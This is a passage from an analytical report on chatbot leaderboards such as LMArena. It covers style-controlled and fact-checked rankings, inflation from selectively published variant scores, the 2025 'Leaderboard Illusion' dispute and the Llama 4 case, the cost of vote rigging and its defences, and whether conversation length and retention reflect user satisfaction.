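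The raw win rates suggest a much stronger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates aren't adjusted for the length of each answer or which model wrote it, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues note that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. If the recent models were also better, they would have won more often whatever their tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which the researchers think reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness.

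The sample answers in LMArena's version of *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also show how closely tone can be tied to content. The sample labeled negative answers a riddle about a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. It scolds the user for including a needless detail, then concludes that the girl has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter might reject it for the scolding or for the arithmetic. The sample labeled very negative bluntly but correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A regression that labels only the tone of answers can't separate the effect of tone on votes from the effect of correctness.

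### The default ranking in late 2026

The style-controlled ranking now appears to be the default for text. LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks benchmarks, describes it as the default view in Arena's results of October 28, 2026. Arena's public archive of past rankings, released in April 2026, has results with and without style control for text, questions about images, documents and web search. Organisers can also reuse the method, since LMArena's free software package *Arena-Rank* includes the style-controlled ranking among its examples. Scale AI, which runs a rival ranking based on user preferences, covers the effect of style control in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

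It is less clear whether the standard correction includes tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues said they would soon add it to every category, but LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, lists only token and formatting counts as the data for style control. The post also reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. This is reassuring for anyone comparing corrected scores from different months, though a stable coefficient can still combine the effects of padding and explanation.

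In August 2025, LMArena made an exception for models with web search and made the uncorrected ranking their default, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there. It didn't explain the difference in its changelog. Search answers come with links to sources, and a long list of links may make an answer look reliable to a voter who opens none of them. An organiser could correct for the number of links, but would face the same problem as with length. Links that support an answer's claims are part of its quality, and the correction would penalise them as much as links that support nothing. Checking a sample of the links would be slower, but it would show whether they support the claims, which is what voters need to know.

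### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with a check of whether the answers are true. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that both this ranking and style control address the worry that voters will choose a false answer because it is well presented. The new ranking checks for the false statements themselves rather than for signs of good presentation, as style control does.

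The check covers a random sample of battles. Software extracts each claim that someone could verify on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. A Bradley-Terry model then fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual comparisons, with 25% of the weight on the latter. By launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims and rated about 87% of those in ordinary text battles as true.

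Averaging accuracy across an answer's claims favours caution. An answer with two claims, both true, wins the factual comparison against one with nine true claims out of ten, despite containing far less information. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a mostly truthful one and beats a mostly false one. Arena relies on the votes, which still have 75% of the weight, to keep evasive models from reaching the top. The verdicts also depend on software, and Arena describes the checking as very pedantic.

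Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Earlier Claude models had risen under style control in 2024 and 2025. The two results don't conflict, because they cover different versions, but they suggest that a model with plainer answers isn't necessarily more accurate.

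Arena also argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. This is a good reason to keep publishing the uncorrected ranking, because someone choosing a chatbot for customers will get its headings and tone along with its facts. The corrected ranking estimates which chatbot people would prefer if both wrote at the same length and in the same format, which is more useful to a developer who can change the style later.

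### Correcting the score or withholding the feature

Style control changes only the published score, not the chatbots or the votes. MILABOT's developers instead withheld speech-recognition confidence from their system, so it could not base its choices on that number.

Correcting the leaderboard for length does not change the underlying votes, which matters most when developers train on them. Besides the conversations it shares with developers, Arena has released a public dataset of 140,000 conversations with votes. Longer answers still win more often in the raw votes, so a reward model trained on them will learn to prefer length unless the developer adjusts for length separately.

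The corrected ranking does change incentives for developers who care about their place in it. In the invented example above, padding lowers a model's score by 26 points, so developers have no reason to add it. But useful explanation adds no points, and flattery adds as many as before. A developer might therefore cut explanations that users value, or work on tone if the correction covers only length and formatting. Correcting for more traits fixes some of these problems, but each added correction can also remove credit that a model deserved.

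An organiser can instead hide some features from voters. If the site showed every answer as plain text, headings and bold type could not influence the votes, and training on those votes would not reward them. This would suit a contest about small talk but would be a poor way to judge answers that need a table or a block of code. A strict word limit would similarly reduce the reward for length, but it would not suit questions that need a long answer. An organiser cannot hide tone without rewriting the answers.

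Organisers should therefore ban a feature only if users would lose little without it. Length and tone are part of a good answer, so organisers can instead publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side, with the coefficients and their margins of error. When they share the votes, they should also include the style measurements for each answer so that developers can adjust their training data.

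## Preventing selective submission and organised voting

A developer can raise a chatbot's published score without improving the chatbot. The developer can test many versions and publish only the luckiest score, enter a version that customers never get, or arrange false votes. Style control does not prevent any of this, so organisers also need rules about what developers may submit and checks on who votes.

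### Why the best of several scores is too high

A developer could enter two identical copies of a model under different aliases and keep only the higher score. Each score is the model's true strength plus an error, and the errors differ because different people vote on different prompts. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If both scores have a standard error of s, the gap averages 2s/√π, so the higher score is too high by s/√π, or 0.56s, on average. This inflation comes entirely from discarding the lower score, as every vote is honest.

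With more copies, the expected inflation keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic, because it takes about 1,200 decisive votes against equally strong opponents to reduce it to that level, and Arena lists models with as few as 1,000 votes. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of decisive votes between them instead of 50%.

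The same calculation applies to MILABOT's first live test, in which Q-learning had the best score of six policies, 3.15 stars. The six scores average 2.875, and each has a standard error of about 0.107. If all six policies had been equally good, luck alone would have lifted the best score to about 2.875 + 1.27 × 0.107 = 3.01, which accounts for about half of Q-learning's lead over the average. Luck probably wasn't the whole explanation, since six equal policies would produce a lead as large as Q-learning's only about 1.5% of the time. The MILABOT papers don't give these figures, but the developers published all six scores, so readers can work them out, which would be impossible from the winner's score alone.

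Variants usually differ in quality too. If τ is the standard deviation of their true strengths and c is the multiplier in the table's middle column, the winning score exceeds the average variant's true strength by c√(τ² + s²) on average, and c·s²/√(τ² + s²) of that is luck. With 27 variants, τ = 20 and s = 10, the winner scores about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points reflect voters' real preference for the winner, and 9 are luck.

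Fresh votes remove the part of a chatbot's rating that came from luck in the test, but not its real advantage. If an organiser adds them to the test votes, this inflation shrinks in proportion to the test's share of the total. An inflation of 20 points after 1,200 test votes falls to 10 after 1,200 fresh votes and to 2 after 10,800. If only the fresh votes count, it disappears at once. But companies advertise their rank at launch, before most of the fresh votes have come in.

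### The 2025 dispute over private testing

In spring 2025, Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. They disclose in the paper that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Chatbot Arena's organisers also had a stake in the argument, since the site depends on its reputation for fairness.

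*The Leaderboard Illusion* combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its evidence about private variants comes from 5,800 battles that the researchers collected from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it and accepted the answer if the model consistently named the same company. They counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but only one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the researchers warn that some attributions may be mistaken. The abstract of the paper's conference version attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

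The organisers answered many of the claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Reply from LMArena | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Only some companies knew they could test many private variants | The testing policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone | Factual |
| Companies can publish only their best variant's score | Helping companies find their best model is a good thing | Policy |
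| Testing many variants can add about 100 points | It adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and less as fresh votes arrive | Factual |
| Identical submissions received different scores | The margins of error overlap | Interpretation |
| Proprietary models receive most of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, and the best models appear more often by design | Partly definition, mostly policy |
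| The site silently retired 205 models | The site will mark retired models clearly | Policy |
| Training on Arena data improved results by 112% | The test used a software judge instead of Arena voters | Factual |

Both sides have some evidence on the first point. LMArena reports that in the first months of 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will state that every provider may test several variants. The public could therefore read that private testing existed, but not this rule, which mattered most. The researchers infer from the absence of academic laboratories that only certain companies knew about it. That is possible, but small laboratories also have fewer variants to test.

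The dispute over publishing only the best score is about what the leaderboard is for. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' first answer, which is that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. He objects that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and he wants a footnote giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the rest. The Decoder reports that the organisers also argued that testing is good if it helps models suit millions of people. If Arena's voters want what other users want, this argument justifies the part of the winning variant's advantage that is real, but not the part that is due to luck. Companies could still test variants if the other scores were published.

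### How much private testing adds

The researchers estimated the gain by simulation. They created variants with an average score of 1,200, generated battles for them and recorded the highest score. With 20 variants, the highest score was about 50 points above the baseline. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, which would require the variants' scores to be more than twice as spread out. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the gain is directly proportional to the spread.

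The organisers' estimate of 11 points seems to include only the effect of luck. By the method described above, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high by chance. The simulation also allows for real differences between variants, so the two sides' estimates conflict less than they appear to.

In March 2025 the researchers also ran a live test, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. The reply about overlapping margins is correct, because the 17-point gap is within the 95% margin of about 30 points for a difference between two such scores. But the researchers' argument doesn't depend on the gap being significant. The copies were identical, so the gap had to be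 due to chance, and a company that published only the higher score would still rank above the four models in between.

In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

If people judge a company by its highest-ranked model, it can get a similar advantage by publishing near-identical models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates this, treating Arena's scores of January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. For some models, adding one copy raised the best rank by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair, where scores are noisier.

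### Unequal data and retired models

A developer gets more data by entering extra variants, as it does from extra battles. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that runs its own model can record every prompt the model receives, while the developer of a model hosted elsewhere depends on what the organisers share.

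*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Another 41 models, which the paper classes as fully open-source, received 8.9%. LMArena takes roughly that 8.9% as the paper's estimate for all open models and calls it a serious undercount. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%, so the two sides differ mainly over which models to call open.

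The paper also reports that individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Peak days can exaggerate the difference, since a new model may get many extra battles at launch. The totals for the whole period are better evidence, and they also show a large imbalance. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the site should give visitors the best answers or developers equal amounts of data.

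The site also stops showing older models to make room for new ones. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The site removed 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, so about one proprietary model in five stayed active, compared with about one open model in eight.

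Retiring a model can make its score misleading if users' requests change afterwards. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a model that is good at Russian but was retired early would now be underrated. In one of the paper's simulations, four models were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then in 1,000 more mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway changed the final rank of all four.

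Retirements can also leave too few links between old and new models. For the Bradley-Terry model to give definite scores, however the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 votes, the ranking was wrong when groups of models rarely faced each other. The researchers don't show that this has happened on the real site, which has far more votes, but an organiser can easily check for this problem before retiring a model.

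### Whether Arena data helps a model win

To measure how much the extra data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, differing only in the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For ArenaHard, they used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

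| Arena conversations in the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% improvement is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena is right that no human voted in this test, so the result can't show how far the model would have risen on the public leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations. Even so, the gain is much too large to be chance with 500 prompts. The model evidently learned something from Arena data that led to higher scores from the software judge.

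The researchers go further and conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The exam results are weak support for this, because a model can learn to write much better answers without getting more multiple-choice questions right. Human judges and new prompts from another source would be a better test. A more direct reason to think that recent data gives an advantage is that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

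### Llama 4 Maverick

In the Llama 4 case mentioned earlier, the problem was that the ranked model differed from the released one. The Arena entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had acknowledged in fine print that the entry was an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

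In a statement reproduced by Willison, the organisers said they were releasing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles for the public to examine. Digital Watch describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more engaging than the released model's, and users noticed that the released model didn't fill its answers with emojis. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied accusations of manipulating benchmark scores.

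Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when Arena's voters judged the released model, it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The visible difference in style suggests that most of the fall was real and not due to luck in the earlier score. Testing 27 variants may have helped Meta find a style that voters liked, but outsiders can't tell how much it helped without the other variants' scores.

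Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, so it didn't completely hide the difference. But even readers who noticed the label couldn't download the model that earned second place. The organisers' most effective remedy was to collect votes on the released model. A rule requiring this from the start would have prevented the confusion, whatever Meta intended.

### How many false votes would move a model

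Researchers have estimated the effect of organised voting by adding false votes to copies of Arena's past records. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used records of about 1.7 million votes. According to the paper's text, moving a leading model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 false votes, but some one-place moves in its table took more, including 1,236 to lift the fourth-ranked model to third. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes.

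In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) worked with a similar number of votes and found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank. Their method needs fewer because it also uses votes on matchups between other models, which slightly affect that model's Bradley-Terry score.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Moving a chatbot two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate. The researchers expect Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, to be as vulnerable as their dataset.

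A few thousand votes can matter among millions because a model's rating depends much more on the number of genuine votes for that model and its close rivals than on the site's total. Suppose a model has won half of 20,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents. Adding 1,000 false wins raises its odds from 10,000:10,000 to 11,000:10,000, which is worth 400 × log₁₀(1.1) = 17 points. With only 2,000 genuine votes, the same 1,000 false wins would be worth 120 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that the top two models can also be so close that a couple of honest votes decide which comes first.

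All these estimates come from simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a careful campaign would look like ordinary voting.

Random assignment makes organised voting harder because false voters can't choose which systems they meet. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 false votes but about 206,000 conversations, because most of them were with other models. Hiding the models' names helps less than it seems to, because software could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) describes more accurate software that reduced the number of conversations needed by about 19%.

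Suppose a socialbot in a star-rating contest has 10,000 ratings averaging 3.0. Raising the average by 0.1 would take about 526 false five-star ratings. If the organiser assigns users at random to fifteen socialbots, supporters would need roughly 7,900 conversations to give that many. If the organiser also counts only each person's first rating, the false ratings would have to come from about 526 different people.

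### What accounts, limits and detection achieve

No defence can stop someone who is willing to pay enough real people to vote, but an organiser can make false votes expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* expresses the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of recognition software),

where N is the number of actions, such as conversations or votes, m is the number the site allows per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With no limits and no checks, only the last term matters, and the researchers put it at about $440. Even then, Chatbot Arena had bot detection and other protections, so a real attack would have cost more.

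Requiring people to log in makes accounts harder to create, because each one needs an email address, phone number or social media profile. Honest users usually have one of these already. However, some may leave or ask different questions if they can't stay anonymous, which would change whose preferences the ranking measures.

A rate limit makes an attacker use more accounts. To hold 206,000 conversations, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts at a limit of 100 conversations per account, and 10,300 at a limit of 20. The researchers suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example by setting it at the median. A median limit would restrict about half of honest users, so an organiser should probably choose a level that only one or two in a hundred of them ever reach. Limiting how many battles a user may skip without voting, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend, also helps,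 because a false voter may skip most battles while waiting for a particular model. This limit has to be generous too, since many honest users leave without voting.

Anomaly detection looks for accounts that vote unlike other people. If P(xᵢ) is the probability that an ordinary user would make choice i, the software calculates

T = −2 Σ ln P(xᵢ)

and flags the account if T is higher than in 99% of simulated honest histories. In the researchers' tests, this caught careless attackers but missed those who imitated ordinary users. Publishing slightly altered scores made the imitators easier to catch, but it also moved models to the wrong places in the public ranking. It would also conflict with openness. In 2025, LMArena promised to release every vote behind its public leaderboard so that others could reproduce the scores, which they couldn't do if the published scores contained deliberate errors.

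By design, the test also flags 1% of honest users, or 10,000 out of a million. Some of them will have unusual tastes, and deleting their votes would make users seem to agree more than they do. It would be better to respond to a flag by asking for further proof of identity, or by checking whether many flagged accounts favour the same model.

CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, make every action take more effort, but they also annoy honest voters. Rejecting repeated prompts forces attackers to keep preparing new ones, at an estimated $2.20 each, but honest voters also repeat one another's prompts. In Cohere's sample, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, so giving repeated prompts less weight is safer than rejecting them.

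A ranking can be manipulated even if every vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues found that submitting many prompts in one language could raise a model that was good at that language by up to 15 places. They suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight. However, each vote in a rare language would then count for far more than a vote in English, which could attract false voters to small groups. An organiser could instead fix the weights in advance to match the people the chatbots are meant to serve.

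In the same study, adding copies of carefully chosen rival models raised some models by up to 15 places. When the researchers gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models, the largest gain fell to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Limiting near-identical entries is simpler and doesn't change how other models are scored.

### The rules now and a checklist

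The testing rules that Arena (2026) published on April 30 limit the number of private variants only by the site's capacity. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Once testing of a public model begins, however, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

If a developer releases a model that it has tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025, LMArena proposed this only for models with more than ten variants tested in parallel, with a requirement of 2,000 fresh votes. The rule now covers every privately tested model, but Arena doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed or whether the final score still includes the votes from the test. If it does, some of the luck would remain.

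Arena applies a stricter rule to models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also requires at least 30 days of access. These conditions directly address the Llama 4 problem, and none of them were in the policy that LMArena published in September 2025. Developers may still choose the standing instructions their public model follows on Arena, so customers who use other instructions may get different answers.

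*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended five changes. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and has moved closer to equal sampling. Its April policy sets no cap on private variants, though the researchers suggested a limit of three at a time. It also does not require publishing every private score or retiring open and proprietary models at equal rates. Arena has changed its policy since April, so entrants should read the current version before submitting a model.

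An organiser who wants to prevent these problems should:

- set the same limit on private variants for every entrant, and publish how many each one tested and all their scores
- calculate the final score only from votes cast after the entrant has fixed its version
- check that the ranked version, including its standing instructions, is the one the public can use
- publish each entrant's share of battles and data, and the reasons for retiring any model
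- keep enough battles between old and new models to connect their scores
- fix the rules for excluding suspicious votes in advance, as with any other filter, and publish how many votes they exclude
- let an independent auditor see the complete voting records, since public data usually leaves out private tests and suspicious votes.

Before relying on a result, a reader should ask:

- Is this exact version available, and does it have the same settings?
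- How many variants did the developer test, and did it publish the other scores?
- How many votes has the model received since its release, and is the score still preliminary?
- Is the lead larger than luck would produce? If a developer tested 27 variants and the standard error is 10 points, a 15-point lead is less than the inflation to expect from choosing the best of 27 equal variants.

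## Checking a competition score against satisfaction in use

Even an honest, correctly counted vote records only what somebody thought after one conversation. A person choosing a chatbot for a household or a company wants to know whether people will be satisfied after weeks of using it. If a score is a good guide to that, other people who talk to the same chatbots should rank them similarly. Chatbots with higher scores should also do better on measures of later user behaviour, such as whether users come back or finish what they set out to do. The score should keep agreeing with these other measures after developers start training on it, since training can raise a score without improving the other measures.

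Agreement between raters is the easiest of these to check, and it is also the weakest evidence.

### Amazon's employee judges

The employees who volunteered as judges in the 2017 Alexa Prize talked to the same fifteen socialbots as the public. Amazon's software assigned socialbots to them at random, as it did for the public, and did not identify them. Ram and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the judges' ranking and the public's. If this is a rank correlation, a socialbot's place in the two rankings typically differed by about one and a half. Because there were only fifteen socialbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.98.

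The agreement is more impressive because Amazon asked the two groups different questions. Judges rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was, while the public said how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again. The agreement also means that the children whom MILABOT's developers noticed among the public probably did not change the order much, since the employees were presumably adults.

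The judges' ratings were 20% lower on average than the public's, but the correlation between them does not reflect this difference. The correlation would be the same whether every judge scored 20% below the public or gave equal scores. The comparison therefore supports the ranking of the socialbots but provides little evidence of how good any of them was.

Venkatesh and colleagues report the same two figures for the engagement recruits described earlier. The two papers may be describing one result in different ways, so it is safer not to count them as separate confirmations.

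Two groups can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose both groups give higher ratings to socialbots that sound confident, although confidence is unrelated to long-term satisfaction. If satisfaction and confidence each account for half of the variation the groups share, the two groups' ratings could have a correlation of 0.93 with each other but only √(0.93 × 0.5) ≈ 0.68 with satisfaction.

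In 2017, the most likely shared bias came from the short conversations, which gave neither group much chance to notice repetition. A second group of raters is most useful when it differs from the public on the factor that the organiser is worried about. A hundred people who had each used one socialbot for two weeks would have been a better check on repetition than a thousand more first-time users.

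### When a long conversation is a good sign

Conversation length is an attractive proxy because users can't decline to provide it. Venkatesh and colleagues compared conversation length and several other measures with the average ratings from all users and from the recruits who rated engagement.

| Measure | Correlation with all users' ratings | Correlation with recruits' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incoherent replies | −0.88 | −0.82 |
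| Median length of conversation in time | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Depth (average number of turns in a row on one subject) | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Average frequency of topics | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Coverage of different subjects | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Number of distinct topic keywords | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The last three correlations with all users' ratings are not statistically significant. The recruits seem to have cared a little more about variety, perhaps because Amazon had asked them to judge how interesting the conversation was.

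These correlations between averages show that socialbots with longer conversations also tended to have higher ratings. That could be true even if users of the same socialbot were no happier when they talked for longer. A socialbot that understands people well may produce longer conversations and better ratings without either causing the other. MILABOT's first live test compared versions of a single system, and its results look quite different.

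In that test, REINFORCE had the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 messages from the user and system combined, and scored 2.86 stars. Q-learning had the highest score, 3.15, but averaged 30.3 messages, the second-lowest of the six policies. Across all six, the correlation between length and score was about −0.12. Six noisy averages can't rule out a relationship, and even the 7.3-message gap between REINFORCE and Q-learning has a margin of error of 8.6. But the test doesn't support the idea that people most like the policy that keeps them talking longest.

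MILABOT's developers also sorted the scores by length of conversation. The averages in the table below give each of the six policies equal weight.

| Messages in the conversation | Average score | Range across the six policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 3.08 | 2.88 to 3.46 |
| 10 to 19 | 2.59 | 2.45 to 2.72 |
| 20 to 39 | 2.73 | 2.19 to 3.19 |
| 40 or more | 3.12 | 2.90 to 3.31 |

All six policies scored lower in conversations of 10 to 19 messages than in either the shortest or the longest ones. Each policy had only 30 to 70 ratings in each row, but the dip is unlikely to be chance because it appears in all six. A single correlation would show little of it, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits.

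The test doesn't show why short conversations were rated so highly. Some people may have wanted only a quick look and enjoyed it. Others may have left quickly in annoyance without giving a rating, so that mostly satisfied users remain in the first row. The users in the second row may have given up after a fair try. If so, a conversation of 15 messages is a worse sign than one of five, and an organiser who rewards length would rank the two in the wrong order.

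Failure can also make a conversation longer. Suppose a user wants N successful exchanges, each attempt fails with probability q, and the user repeats the message until it works. The conversation takes N / (1 − q) exchanges on average. With N = 20, that is about 22 exchanges if one attempt in ten fails and 25 if one in five does. A chatbot that fails more often therefore has longer conversations, as long as its users don't give up.

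Researchers disagree about how often poor replies make conversations longer. Venkatesh and colleagues recognise that misunderstandings can add turns and frustrate people, but they conclude from a random sample of conversations that the effect was negligible. They don't give the size of the sample or say how many of its conversations involved frustrated users. MILABOT's developers suspected that some of REINFORCE's long conversations came from users who kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer, but their evidence is also weak. Users' messages to REINFORCE were negative 6.25% of the time, compared with 5.41% for Q-learning, a difference well within the margin of error. An organiser could measure the effect in a particular contest by having annotators count the messages in which users repeat or correct themselves, and then reporting conversation length without those messages.

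Adding material to a conversation doesn't necessarily lengthen it either. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a test by an Alexa Prize team that expected a longer opening chat to produce longer conversations. Half of the users got three opening questions, such as "What are your hobbies?", and the other half got eight. After a week, with 906 and 883 rated conversations, the two versions were almost identical on every measure. Users apparently left at about the same point with either version. The test could still have missed a difference in ratings of less than about 0.14 stars.

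### Thirty days on the Chai app

Coming back takes more commitment than carrying on, so return visits might be a better sign of satisfaction than length. The most informative test comes from Chai Research, a company whose app lets people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained three reward models on signals that users left behind without being asked anything:

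- whether the user carried on with the conversation after a reply
- whether the user accepted the reply instead of pressing a button to have it rewritten
- whether the user did both.

For each response, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted score. In the main test, separate groups of new users talked to the chatbot for thirty days with one of the three reward models or with none. The company's retention tests use groups of at least 10,000 people. Day-30 retention is the share of users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table shows how each reward model changed the results compared with using none.

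| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies rewritten | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Of the three versions, the one with the longest conversations and the largest fall in rewritten replies had the lowest retention, so a team that judged them by either short-term measure would have chosen the version that brought the fewest people back. Training the chatbot to avoid replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations but roughly doubled the gain in retention.

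The evidence for that last comparison is limited. The paper doesn't specify whether its margins are standard errors or 95% limits. If they are standard errors, the gap of 12.6 points between the first two rows is about two standard errors, which is only just significant. The combined version's lead over the second row could easily be due to chance. The paper is also an unfinished company preprint, with some results still given as "X%". According to its abstract, raising conversation length by up to 70% "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the version that achieved that rise lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

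The Chai results also show that conversation length depends on things other than the quality of the replies. Adding a one-second delay before each reply made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

The app asks for a star rating on about 5% of replies, and 84.3% of those ratings are four stars, the maximum. The team also trained reward models on these ratings. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Avoiding the few bad replies evidently mattered more than aiming for four stars. The team reports only the effect on length, not whether training on ratings brings people back, which is the important question for a live competition.

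### Whether coming back means being satisfied

Retention is a good sign of satisfaction, especially with a chatbot meant for entertainment, because people don't usually return for a month to something they dislike when they can easily stop. But people may also return out of habit or loneliness, or because their friends use the same app, and a satisfied user may never return because they have finished the story or solved the problem. Irvine and colleagues didn't report how people felt about the chatbot after thirty days, so their test can't distinguish users who were glad to come back from those who found it hard to stay away.

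*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper by Chai's researchers, acknowledges part of this problem. It says that retention may not match the measures "of true interest", and replaces it with the average time users spend on the app. Time spent has the same weakness, because compulsive use also increases it.

The paper's model of how engagement fades is more useful. It assumes that engagement t days after people start is roughly E(t) = αtᵞ, where α is the level at the start and γ, normally negative, sets how quickly interest fades. The ratio between a new version and the old one is then

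(α₁ / α₀) × t^(γ₁ − γ₀).

Suppose the two versions are level on day one and γ is 0.1 higher for the new one. By day 30 the new version leads by 30^0.1 − 1, or about 41%. Irvine and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the advantage in retention grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of days. A rating after a first conversation measures something like α, so it can't detect a difference in γ, which is what matters to somebody who plans to keep the chatbot.

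Chai Research could test this directly, because it has run a competition in the same app. It opened its Chaiverse platform to outside developers in April 2023. One of its engineers explains that the system gives a user one of the submitted models, usually a recent one, and asks for a thumbs-up and a written comment after some messages or when the user leaves. According to Chai Research's *Chaiverse*, these ratings come from people who chose to enter the app's arena mode, and leaderboard places determine who shares a $1 million prize.

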